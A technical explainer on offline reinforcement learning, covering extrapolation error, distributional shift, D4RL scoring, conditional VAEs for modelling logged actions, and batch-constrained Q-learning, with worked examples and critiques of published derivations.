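# Variational autoencoders as behaviour-policy and dynamics models in offline reinforcement learning

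## How offline reinforcement learning works and why unseen actions mislead it

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns how to act from a fixed dataset of recorded decisions and their consequences, without trying any actions itself. The dataset might hold the treatment histories of hospital patients or the logs of a robot arm. The results are reliable only near the situations and actions the data cover, so many methods first fit a model of the data and then use it to keep the learning close to them. One common choice is the variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that learns to generate new examples resembling its training data. Here it generates either actions that the data collectors would plausibly have taken or states that would plausibly follow an action. Such a model is needed because of how reinforcement learning estimates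 the value of an action.

### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment returns a reward $r$ (a single number) and a next state $s'$, whose probabilities depend only on $s$ and $a$. A common example in this literature is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its state includes joint angles and velocities, an action sets the torque at each joint, and most of the reward comes from moving forward without falling.

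A policy $\pi$ is a rule for picking an action in each state. The usual measure of its quality is the expected return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight.

The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It obeys the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the immediate reward and the discounted value of what comes next:

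$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s', \pi(s'))\right]$$

Q-learning, one of the oldest algorithms in the field, turns this into a training procedure. It takes a recorded transition $(s,a,r,s')$, computes the Bellman target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

and moves the current estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards $y$. The target contains an estimate of its own, $Q(s',a')$, and researchers call this practice of building one estimate on another bootstrapping.

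When actions are continuous, as torques are, an algorithm can't check every $a'$ to find the maximum. Actor-critic methods instead train a critic network to estimate the Q-function and an actor network to output an action for each state. Training pushes the actor towards actions with high estimated Q-values, and the critic's target uses the actor's action at $s'$ in place of the maximising action. The experiments below use the actor-critic method Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG).

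### The fixed dataset

In ordinary, online reinforcement learning, the agent acts, records what happened, updates its policy and acts again. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning and DDPG can also reuse old transitions from a buffer, because their target does not depend on which policy chose the recorded action, but they still collect new ones. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline problem as learning without this further collection. A behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$, often unknown, collects a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ once, and the learner does not interact with the environment during training. The behaviour policy may be a mixture of several people or programs.

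In principle, any off-policy algorithm can run offline if its user fills the buffer in advance and collects no new steps. The simplest alternative is behaviour cloning, which ignores rewards and trains a policy to copy the recorded actions. Cloning rarely beats the people or programs it copies, and offline reinforcement learning is appealing because it might. If some recorded journeys lead from A to B and others from B to C, a good method can join them into a route from A to C that nobody travelled. But to do better than the data, the policy has to choose different actions in some situations, and its training then depends on guesses about what those actions would have led to.

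### How the maximum selects errors

Suppose a recorded transition ends in a state $s'$ where the dataset contains one action, with a true value of 10 and a correct estimate of 10. Because the critic is a neural network, it also outputs estimates for actions that are not in the dataset. Suppose three of these each have a true value of 5, and the critic estimates them at 1, 2 and 12. These estimates are right on average, but the maximum over all four actions is 12, which is the estimate for an action with a true value of 5.

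The error then spreads to earlier states. With no immediate reward and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for the preceding state-action pair becomes 11.88 when it should be 9.9. That pair is in the dataset, so even a well-recorded action now has a wrong value, and the next update carries the error one step further back. The policy at $s'$ has also switched from an action worth 10 to one worth 5.

An online agent would correct an overestimate by trying the action, observing the poor result and lowering the estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, note that overestimation can even help online, because it leads the agent to explore where it has least experience. An offline agent cannot try the action, so the poor result never enters its data. Fujimoto et al. call the underlying problem extrapolation error, meaning error in a value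 estimate that comes from evaluating state-action pairs the dataset does not cover. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) traces the difficulty to the same term, $Q(s',a')$, and lists the usual ways to stabilise online training, such as slowly updated copies of the critic. These methods reduce fluctuations in the estimate but add no information about the missing action.

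### A worked example with two states

Fujimoto and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. The environment has only two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$. In either of them, the agent can choose action $a_0$ or action $a_1$. Taking $a_1$ in $s_0$ gives a reward of 1, and every other state-action pair gives 0. The dataset holds two transitions, both from the optimal policy: $a_1$ in $s_0$ leads to $s_1$ with reward 1, and $a_0$ in $s_1$ leads back to $s_0$ with reward 0.

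Their learner is kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method without neural networks. It values an action in a given state by averaging over recorded uses of that same action, with more weight on nearby states. Each action here has only one recorded use, so the average has one member and the method assigns its value to both states. For the recorded pairs the equations are

$$Q(s_0,a_1) = 1 + \gamma Q(s_1,a_0), \qquad Q(s_1,a_0) = \gamma Q(s_0,a_1)$$

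with the solution $Q(s_0,a_1) = 1/(1-\gamma^2)$ and $Q(s_1,a_0) = \gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ these come to 5.26 and 4.74, and both are exactly right.

| State | Action | In the dataset? | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | $a_1$ | yes | 5.26 |
| $s_0$ | $a_0$ | no | 4.74 (copied from $s_1$) |
| $s_1$ | $a_0$ | yes | 4.74 |
| $s_1$ | $a_1$ | no | 5.26 (copied from $s_0$) |

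In $s_1$ the estimated value is 4.74 for $a_0$ and 5.26 for $a_1$, so the policy takes $a_1$, which earns nothing there. The policy therefore always picks $a_1$. Fujimoto and colleagues describe this as a failure, so $a_1$ must leave the agent in $s_1$. Returning to $s_0$, the only other state, would have been just as good as taking $a_0$. The agent collects at most one reward and then zeros, although its data showed only optimal behaviour and its estimates for those data were perfect.

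This learner kept the copied values out of its targets because it took the maximum at the next state over recorded actions only. Q-learning with a neural network has no such restriction. If the target may use the copied 5.26 in $s_1$, each estimate for $a_1$ raises the next one: $1 + 0.9 \times 5.26 = 5.74$, then 6.16, and so on up to 10, nearly double the true value of the recorded pair. It stops at 10 only because the copying is exact. If the network instead rated the unseen pair at $\kappa$ times the recorded one, each round would multiply the estimate by $\gamma\kappa$ before adding the reward, and the values would grow without limit once $\gamma\kappa$ reached 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this happens if the network overrates the unseen pair by just over one per cent.

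### Three causes of extrapolation error

Fujimoto and colleagues name absent data, model bias and training mismatch.

The example illustrates absent data. The dataset does not contain a pair $(s',a')$, so the estimate depends on how the network interpolates or extrapolates from its training points. If the dataset has no similar pairs either, the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong.

Model bias arises when outcomes are random, because the algorithm averages over the finite sample of next states in the dataset. If an action succeeds half the time but the dataset contains only one attempt, which succeeded, the algorithm computes the action's value as if it always succeeds. One record of each state-action pair is enough to remove this bias in a deterministic environment, but no finite number of records is guaranteed to remove it when outcomes are random.

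Training mismatch can occur even when there is enough data. The critic's loss is an average over the dataset, so the network fits common transitions best. A policy that prefers rare transitions relies on the critic where it fits worst. Reweighting the loss towards the policy's own choices helps only if the dataset contains those choices.

For problems small enough to store in a table, the error has an exact form. Let $p$ be the true transition probabilities, $p_{\mathcal{D}}$ the frequencies in the dataset, and $\epsilon(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)$ the true value of a policy minus the value computed from the data. Then, for a policy that picks one action per state,

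$$\epsilon(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big(p(s'|s,a) - p_{\mathcal{D}}(s'|s,a)\big)\big(r + \gamma Q^\pi_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\pi(s'))\big) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\epsilon(s',\pi(s'))$$

The first sum is the fresh error at this step: the gap between real and recorded transitions, weighted by how much those transitions are worth. The second is the error inherited from later steps. For the total to vanish whatever the rewards, real and recorded probabilities must agree at every pair the policy visits. They need not agree anywhere else, which is why keeping a policy near the data can work at all. (Training mismatch does not appear in the formula, because a table, unlike a network, can fit every entry separately.)

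### DDPG on fixed data

To see how much this matters in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG agents on Hopper without letting them act during training. They ran three versions with five random seeds each, and tested each agent over ten episodes every 5,000 steps.

In the *final buffer* experiment, one DDPG agent trained normally for a million steps, with heavy noise, $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.5)$, added to its actions to vary the stored data. A new agent then learned from the complete buffer. Its value estimates were highly unstable, and it performed significantly worse than the agent that had collected the data.

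The *imitation* experiment used a million transitions from expert policies, which were the best five of fifteen trained agents. Despite the good data, the new agent soon began choosing actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

The *concurrent* experiment is the most informative. Two DDPG agents trained together for a million steps on the same growing buffer, but only one acted in the environment. The passive agent did far worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the acting agent's stayed stable. Poor data cannot explain this, since the acting agent learned well from the same transitions. The agents differed in their starting weights and in which agent's mistakes were tested in the environment. When the acting agent overrated an action, it soon took that action, and the outcome went into the buffer.

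These results come from one algorithm on small simulated robots, and they do not show that ordinary off-policy learning always fails offline. In the same paper, DDPG learned two toy tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, from 5,000 steps of random behaviour. Random data can cover the small state and action spaces of these tasks. Levine and colleagues also cite QT-Opt, a Q-learning system that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged robot trials, though further online practice improved it considerably. The successes and failures seem to differ in how well the data cover the possible states and actions, and good coverage is hard to get when actions are continuous and high-dimensional. In *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) still warn that DDPG and two of its successors, TD3 and SAC, can fail catastrophically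 when applied unchanged to fixed data.

### Action shift, state shift and environment shift

"Distributional shift" is the field's general term for a mismatch between training data and later use, and it covers three situations that need different remedies.

Action shift means that the learned policy takes actions that are not in the dataset. It causes harm during training, as in the examples above. The next states in the targets all come from the dataset, so only the actions can be unfamiliar at that stage.

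State shift occurs when the policy reaches states that are not in the data. For methods without a learned simulator, it begins at deployment. Levine and colleagues illustrate its effect with a policy that copies optimal actions and errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in its training data. Over a task of $H$ steps, the best possible upper bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with $H^2\epsilon$, because one mistake can lead the policy into unfamiliar states, where the low error rate no longer holds and it may keep making mistakes until the task ends. If an expert could also label the states that the policy reaches, the bound would improve to $H\epsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes respectively, ignoring a constant.

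Environment shift means that the world differs at deployment, for example because a joint has worn, the load is heavier or the camera is new. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from poor coverage, since a policy can move outside its training data while the dynamics stay the same. They reserve the term "distributional shift" for a change in one of the mechanisms that generate the interaction, such as the transitions, the observations or the rewards. No method did best under every kind of change in their experiments and the published benchmarks they examined, so success against one kind is weak evidence that a method will handle another.

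In *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning*, Chen, Ganguly and colleagues (2024) group the main remedies used in offline reinforcement learning by what they modify. The table matches these remedies to the three shifts and adds behaviour cloning and preparation for altered dynamics.

| Remedy | Action shift | State shift | Environment shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | largely avoided | not addressed; errors compound | not addressed |
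| Policy constraint: keep the actor close to the behaviour policy, or at least within its support (the actions that policy might take) | addressed directly | limited indirectly, through smaller deviations | not addressed |
| Penalty in the reward for departing from the behaviour policy | addressed directly | partly, because the penalty also counts future departures | not addressed |
| Pessimistic value regularisation: train the critic to give unsupported actions low values | addressed directly | limited indirectly | not addressed |
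| Dynamics model with a penalty where its predictions are uncertain | addressed | addressed, if the uncertainty estimate is good | not addressed |
| Training for altered dynamics | not addressed by itself | not addressed by itself | addressed for the changes prepared for |

*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts trajectory optimisation, which models whole sequences of states and actions, among the approaches that do not address distributional shift. Chen and colleagues consider it less prone to out-of-distribution actions (those with nothing close to them in the data), because the surrounding sequence constrains each choice. Both views may be right, since a method can avoid a problem much of the time without being designed to prevent it.

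### D4RL and its normalised score

Comparing these remedies requires measuring how well a learned policy performs, which is hard to do from the dataset alone. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that estimates of a policy's worth from logged data are themselves vulnerable to distributional shift. In most papers, researchers therefore train policies on fixed data and test them in a simulator. The standard collection is D4RL (Datasets for Deep Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning), which Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) released and which was still in use in 2026. Its datasets typically contain a million steps.

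Its best-known part covers three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with several grades of data for each:

- *random*: a million steps from an untrained policy;
- *medium*: a million steps from a policy whose training stopped early;
- *medium-replay*: everything in the training buffer up to that point, about 200,000 steps for Hopper and 100,000 for each of the others;
- *medium-expert*: two million steps, half from an expert and half from a weaker policy.

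Other tasks include AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. The data come from runs that often had other destinations, so a policy has to join parts of several runs.

Raw returns differ widely between robots, and D4RL rescales them:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

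A score of 0 matches an agent that acts uniformly at random, and 100 matches an expert. Scores are computed from undiscounted returns, even though training uses a discount. For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reference returns of −280.18 for the random agent and 12,135.0 for the expert, so a policy with a return of 5,000 scores $100 \times 5{,}280.18 / 12{,}415.18 \approx 42.5$, and one point equals about 124 units of return. All datasets for the same robot share these references. A score of 42.5 may therefore be a large improvement on random data but no improvement on medium data, so it needs to be compared with the behaviour policy's score.

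"Expert" also means different things in different tasks. For the three robots, it is an agent trained online with SAC. For AntMaze, it is an estimate of the highest possible score, and papers usually report the percentage of test episodes, out of 100, in which the robot reaches the goal. Scores can exceed 100 wherever the reference is a good agent rather than the highest possible score.

Many researchers have tuned their settings by testing in the simulator, which a hospital or a factory could not do. Fu and colleagues tried to limit this by setting aside some tasks for tuning and others for final evaluation. They also acknowledge that D4RL does little to test how methods handle randomness in the environment, so high scores are better evidence that a method copes with absent data than that it copes with model bias. Because the three robots move under the same physics in the data and in the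 test, their scores don't measure how well a method handles environment shift.

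## Fitting a conditional VAE to the logged actions

Most remedies for action shift need an estimate of which actions the behaviour policy might take in a given state. The dataset seldom includes the policy itself, and when states are continuous, it usually contains only one action per state. Researchers therefore fit a model that generalises across similar states.

The simplest such model is a regression network, which outputs one action per state and is trained to minimise squared error. Suppose the data come from two drivers who met the same obstacle equally often, and one always steered left (−0.8) while the other always steered right (+0.8). The squared error is smallest at the average, 0, so the network learns to steer straight into the obstacle, which neither driver did. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) built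 four simulated navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 valid routes from the same starting view. Their regression policy took the invalid average route in all four tasks and never succeeded.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has a random input, so it can produce different actions in the same state rather than their average. The version used for this is the conditional VAE (CVAE), whose networks also receive the state.

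### Encoder, decoder and prior

The decoder is a network $D(s,z)$ that turns a state $s$ and a latent variable $z$, a vector of random numbers, into an action. To generate an action, we draw $z$ from a fixed distribution called the prior, almost always the standard normal $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$. In the driving example, positive values of $z$ might decode to +0.8 and negative values to −0.8.

The dataset does not include a $z$ for each recorded action, so a second network, the encoder, supplies one during training. It takes the state and the action and outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each coordinate of $z$. These define a normal distribution $q(z|a,s)$ over the latent values that could have produced the action. The decoder is trained to reconstruct the action from a sample of $q$. Generating new actions requires only the decoder and the prior.

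### The evidence lower bound

A good model gives high probability density to the recorded actions. Under the model, the density of an action is an average over all latent values:

$$p(a|s) = \int p(a|z,s)\,p(z)\,dz$$

This integral passes through a neural network and has no closed form. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns it into an average over the encoder's draws, and Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms) then gives a bound:

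$$\log p(a|s) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{p(a|z,s)\,p(z)}{q(z|a,s)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(a|z,s)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|a,s)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Its first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The two sides of the inequality differ by another KL divergence, between $q(z|a,s)$ and the exact distribution $p(z|a,s)$ that the decoder and prior imply, so a better encoder tightens the bound.

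Fujimoto and colleagues print this bound in their appendix with a plus sign before the KL term. This is a misprint, because with a plus sign the encoder could increase the expression without limit by moving its distribution away from the prior. Their training loss has the correct sign.

### From the bound to a training loss

If $p(a|z,s)$ is a normal distribution centred on the decoder's output, with variance $\tau^2$ in every direction, its negative logarithm is the squared error divided by $2\tau^2$, plus a constant. The KL term between two normal distributions also has a closed form. Multiplying the negative ELBO by $2\tau^2$ and dropping the constant leaves

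$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - D(s,z)\|^2 + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right), \qquad \lambda = 2\tau^2$$

where $J$ is the number of latent coordinates. Choosing the KL weight $\lambda$ therefore amounts to assuming a level of noise around the decoded action.

Gradient descent can't differentiate through a random draw, so the reparameterisation trick draws $\epsilon$ from $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ and sets $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$. All the randomness is in $\epsilon$, so the gradient of the reconstruction error can flow back through $\mu$ and $\sigma$ into the encoder. Each training step encodes a batch of recorded state-action pairs, draws one $z$ for each pair, decodes it, and updates the encoder and decoder using the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$.

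### Latent size, KL weight and clipping

Many later methods copied the settings of Fujimoto and colleagues. Their encoder and decoder each have two hidden layers of 750 units, $J$ is twice the number of action dimensions, and $\lambda = 1/(2J)$. Hopper has three torques, each between −1 and 1, so $J = 6$ and $\lambda = 1/12$. This corresponds to decoder noise with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

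*Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) bases its VAE on the same code and lists a KL weight of 0.5. The two figures agree if the code averages the KL term over the $J$ coordinates, whereas the formula sums it. Averaging the squared error over action dimensions also changes the balance between the two terms, so a published weight is hard to interpret without the code.

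Fujimoto and colleagues also clip each coordinate of $z$ to $[-0.5, 0.5]$ when they generate actions, to keep the decoder from generalising beyond what it has seen. Only 38 per cent of standard normal draws fall inside that range, and clipping moves the other 62 per cent onto its edges. For Hopper, where $z$ has six coordinates, all six fall inside the range in only 0.3 per cent of draws, so nearly every generated action comes from the boundary of the permitted box. The clipped samples stay near the centre of the prior, but their frequencies no longer match those the model learned.

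### What lies between two recorded actions

In the driving example, a CVAE can produce both −0.8 and +0.8. Its decoder is a continuous function of $z$, though, so it cannot jump from one to the other and must pass through every action between them. Let the decoder be a ramp, $D(z) = Lz$, cut off at −0.8 and +0.8. The steeper the ramp, the fewer draws of $z$ land on it:

| Steepness $L$ | Samples that match neither driver, without clipping | Largest action once $z$ is clipped at 0.5 |
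|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.8 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.8 |
| 80 | 0.8% | 0.8 |

The top row also shows that clipping can make the samples worse. On a shallow ramp, the recorded actions lie outside the clipped range, so every sample is an action that neither driver took.

No other decoder of the same steepness can do better while producing the two actions equally often. This follows from a theorem by Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022, *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*) that holds for any number of latent coordinates. They also trained a VAE on 50,000 numbers drawn from two bell curves of standard deviation 1, centred at −10 and +10. The VAE reproduced both curves but also generated many values in the gap between them, though about as few as its steepness allowed. An exact match would have needed a steepness of at least $e^{50}$. In their tests,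 the decoder's steepness grew only in proportion to its number of layers and roughly with the logarithm of training time, so training for longer helps little. Diffusion models, which apply their network many times per sample, generate fewer values in the gap.

### Posterior collapse

The opposite failure is posterior collapse, in which the decoder does not use $z$. If the encoder outputs the prior for every action, the KL term is zero and the latent carries no information. The best the decoder can then do is output the average action for each state, as a regression network would.

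Whether collapse gives a lower loss depends on the KL weight. Datres and colleagues prove that a latent which always identifies the correct one of $K$ equally likely modes (separate clusters of valid actions) must carry at least $\log K$ nats of information about the action, and the KL term is at least as large. For the two drivers, this minimum is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The collapsed model has a squared error of $0.8^2 = 0.64$ and a KL term of zero, so a model that separates the drivers perfectly can have the lower loss only if $\lambda$ is below $0.64/0.69 \approx 0.92$. The $1/(2J)$ rule gives 0.25 for a one-dimensional action, well below this limit. But if the drivers had steered −0.2 and +0.2, the limit would be 0.06, and with a weight of 0.25 the collapsed model, which predicts the average action, would have a lower loss than one that separates the drivers perfectly.

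Keeping the weight below the limit is necessary but not sufficient for training to succeed. In the navigation tasks, several runs below the limit missed the target accuracy, and raising the weight sharply reduced the information in the latent and drove the success rate towards zero. Datres and colleagues note that ACT, a widely used robot imitation method built on a CVAE, has a default weight of 10, which they expect to produce single-mode policies.

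A very small KL weight causes a different problem. The average KL term equals the information that $z$ carries about the action plus the mismatch between the prior and the encoder's output pooled over all the actions in a state. If the mismatch is barely penalised, the encoder may use only some regions of the latent space. Draws from the prior then land where the decoder was not trained, and the decoded actions can be far from any in the data even though reconstruction is excellent.

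### Estimating the density of an action

Some methods need to know how likely a particular action is, for example to penalise an actor for choosing rare ones. The ELBO is already a lower bound on the log-density, and importance sampling tightens it. One encodes the action, draws $L$ latent values $z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(L)}$ from $q(z|a,s)$ and computes

$$\widehat{\log p}(a|s) = \log \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{p(a|z^{(l)},s)\,p(z^{(l)})}{q(z^{(l)}|a,s)}$$

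Draws from the prior would also work in principle, but most of them decode to actions far from $a$ and contribute almost nothing. The encoder favours latent values that decode to actions near $a$, and dividing by $q$ corrects for this bias. At $L = 1$ the estimate equals the ELBO on average, and it approaches the model's true log-density from below as $L$ grows. Wu and colleagues used $L = 500$ to measure how far their trained policies deviated from the data. During training, they kept $L = 1$ because $L = 1$, 5 and 10 gave similar scores on the simulated robots.

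More samples cannot correct errors in the model itself. For the ramp with a steepness of 8 and decoder noise with a standard deviation of 0.35, as $\lambda = 0.25$ implies, the model's density is about 0.54 at each driver's action and 0.13 at 0. The steering angle that nobody chose therefore has about a quarter of the density of the recorded ones. More than half of that 0.13 comes from the assumed noise, which is absent from the generated samples because the usual practice is to output $D(s,z)$ without adding noise. A CVAE's density estimates and its samples therefore describe slightly different distributions, and clipping $z$ widens the difference.

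Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the errors in CVAE density estimates considerable and use a diffusion model instead. Their method depends on accurate density estimates more than most methods do, because its penalty switches almost fully on or off at a density threshold. A small error near the threshold can switch the penalty on or off, but would only slightly change a penalty proportional to the log-density, like the one in Wu and colleagues' method.

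Even an imperfect CVAE can model density better than a single Gaussian. When Wu and colleagues replaced their CVAE with a Gaussian policy model, the D4RL score fell from 99.3 to 79.9 on Hopper medium-expert, whose data come from two policies of different skill, and from 74.7 to 46.0 on one of the medium-sized AntMaze tasks. On Hopper medium, which has a single behaviour policy, the Gaussian scored higher (96.6 against 86.0). These results fit the idea that the CVAE helps where the data mix several behaviours, although the Gaussian's scores on Hopper medium-expert had a standard deviation of 21.7 points across seeds.

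### Checking a fitted model

A poor generator can go unnoticed for a long time. Fujimoto and colleagues found that slight changes to their settings sometimes made the critic unstable on HalfCheetah, but only after 750,000 or more training steps. They suspected that the VAE had begun to output actions unlike the data, and suggested more training or a better VAE as a remedy. A few inexpensive checks can look for such problems before any policy training begins:

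| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Average the KL term over the dataset | A value near zero means collapse; a value below $\log K$ means the latent cannot identify $K$ equal modes reliably |
| Decode many prior draws in one state | Identical actions, although similar states in the data have clearly different ones |
| Compare reconstructions with samples from the prior | Accurate reconstructions, but samples far from every action recorded in similar states |
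| Decode points between the encodings of two recorded actions | A long stretch of actions that nobody took |

The mean squared error between samples and recorded actions is a misleading measure of sample quality. In the driving example, a perfect sampler picks the wrong driver half the time and has an error of 1.28, while a collapsed model that always outputs 0 has an error of 0.64. The distance to the *nearest* recorded action in similar states is a better test of whether samples are off-support, but it does not reveal a missing mode.

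It also helps to check whether the data have several modes. Datres and colleagues estimated the number of modes per state by clustering the action sequences that followed similar states. Five common simulation benchmarks for robot imitation averaged between 1.0 and 1.2, and plain regression was competitive on them. On a real surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways, the estimate was 2.3 for sequences of 30 actions, and regression failed every time. One generative policy that had collapsed onto a single grasp still succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts, so losing a mode did far less damage there than averaging the two. A CVAE that behaves like regression may therefore do well on many standard benchmarks but fail on data that contain several distinct ways to act.

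### AQL: correcting the generator's output

When a critic's target uses generated actions, the generator's errors can cause errors in the critic's value estimates. Wei, Ye and colleagues (2021) try to quantify this effect in *Boosting Offline Reinforcement Learning with Residual Generative Modeling* and propose a remedy, action-conditioned Q-learning (AQL).

They start from the formula for extrapolation error in a table-sized problem, given earlier, and write the cloned policy as the behaviour policy plus a generative error, $\pi_\beta(a|s) + \epsilon_g(a|s)$. The value error becomes

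$$\epsilon(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big(p - p_{\mathcal{D}}\big)\Big(r + \gamma \sum_{a'} (\pi_\beta + \epsilon_g)\, Q_{\mathcal{D}}(s',a')\Big) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p \sum_{a'} (\pi_\beta + \epsilon_g)\,\epsilon(s',a')$$

where $p$ and $p_{\mathcal{D}}$ are the real and recorded probabilities of reaching $s'$. They conclude that the worst-case value error grows in proportion to the largest generative error and the number of actions $|\mathcal{A}|$, and with the square of the task length $H$.

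The formula holds for the value of the cloned policy. The generative error appears only multiplied by the transition gap $p - p_{\mathcal{D}}$ or by value errors from later steps. As with the original formula, the value error is zero if the recorded transitions are correct wherever the policy goes, so a bad generator causes value error only by proposing actions whose outcomes are missing from the data or misrepresented in it. An offline algorithm also chooses among the generated actions by their estimated value, and the formula does not cover that choice.

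The conclusions about scaling have much weaker support:

- The theorem puts a floor under the worst-case error. A smaller generative error lowers the floor, but nothing in the theorem caps the error.
- Its last step replaces each generative error with the largest one, inside products that can be negative, so the inequality need not hold.
- The factor $|\mathcal{A}|$ counts actions, and has no clear meaning for continuous torques.
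- The factor $H^2$ comes from the bound on a cloned policy's accumulated mistakes when it runs in the environment, which is a different quantity from the generator's error in a given state.
- The main text measures the value error from the optimal policy's Q-function, while the appendix starts from the Q-function of the policy under evaluation. The formula holds only for the appendix's version.

The derivation is best read as a reason to want an accurate generator. It does not predict how much a given improvement will help.

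AQL's remedy is a second network that takes the state and the CVAE's reconstructed action and outputs a corrected action. Both networks train together on the CVAE loss plus the distance between the corrected and recorded actions. Wei and colleagues show that, for deterministic policies and under smoothness conditions, no local optimum of a simplified version has a higher training loss than the original generator alone. This result is about how well the model fits recorded actions and guarantees nothing about samples from the prior.

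In their tests on the three simulated robots, AQL's generated actions had a lower mean squared error than those of Fujimoto and colleagues' BCQ and of BEAR, an earlier policy-constraint method that AQL builds on. The comparison with BCQ does not isolate the effect of the residual network, because AQL and BEAR also hold the policy within a fixed distance of the data and BCQ does not. Another weakness is that mean squared error favours averages.

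Over three seeds, AQL achieved higher returns than BEAR on seven of nine datasets, including Hopper expert (3,976 against 3,567), but a much lower return on Walker2d medium (1,764 against 2,717). Wei and colleagues also combined AQL with CQL, a method that lowers the estimated values of unseen actions. The combination scored higher than CQL alone on all nine datasets, though by less than five points on eight of them. On the ninth, Walker2d expert, the score rose from 3 to 70, but AQL alone scored 71.

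They also tried AQL on one-against-one matches in the video game *Honor of Kings*, with 79 discrete actions and a state of 2,823 numbers. AQL learned faster than BCQ and won more often against the game's built-in opponent. However, the agents kept adding new matches to the buffer during training, so this result is about speeding up online learning.

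## Batch-constrained Q-learning: choosing among generated actions

Given a model that generates plausible logged actions, Q-learning can be changed to take the maximum over only those actions. Fujimoto and colleagues built batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) on this idea. They first analysed a version for problems small enough to store in a table, where they could prove what the restriction achieves.

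### The rule for small problems

The tabular algorithm, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQL), differs from ordinary Q-learning only in the condition under the maximum:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'\,:\,(s',a')\in\mathcal{D}} Q(s',a')\Big)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of each update, and the maximum is over the actions recorded in $s'$. The finished policy also chooses only among the actions recorded in the current state. In the earlier two-state example, the only recorded action in $s_1$ is $a_0$, so the policy takes it, and the copied value of 5.26 for $a_1$ has no effect.

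The theorems use two definitions. A policy is *batch-constrained* if the dataset contains every state-action pair that the policy visits. A dataset is *coherent* if every next state in it is either terminal or the start of another recorded transition. Logs of complete episodes are coherent. Deleting transitions at random can make them incoherent, because some states may then have no recorded action to maximise over.

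The proofs compare the real environment with a second decision process whose transition probabilities are the frequencies in the dataset. In this process, a state-action pair absent from the dataset ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the Q-table. Ordinary Q-learning on the dataset converges to the optimal values of this process, so its policy can depend on arbitrary initial values. If every initial value is 100 and real returns never exceed 10, the policy will lead to an unrecorded action.

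In a deterministic environment, a single record shows exactly where a pair leads, so the two processes agree on every recorded pair. Two results follow:

- A policy has no extrapolation error, whatever the rewards, exactly when it is batch-constrained. If the dataset is coherent and includes the start state, at least one such policy exists.
- If the dataset is coherent, BCQL converges to the best batch-constrained policy, given the usual conditions on sampling and on how the learning rate shrinks.

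BCQL converges to the optimal policy under the same conditions as Q-learning. These include visiting every state-action pair infinitely often, so the restriction to pairs in the batch excludes none of them.

Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that BCQL matches or beats the behaviour policy from any recorded state. This is true when the behaviour policy is itself batch-constrained, but it can fail when the behaviour policy is random. Suppose that in some state the behaviour policy tosses a coin to pick between two actions worth 0 and 10, so its average value is 5. If the dataset contains only one visit to that state, and the worse action was taken, BCQL gets 0. The theorem does guarantee that BCQL does at least as well as every *recorded* continuation from that state.

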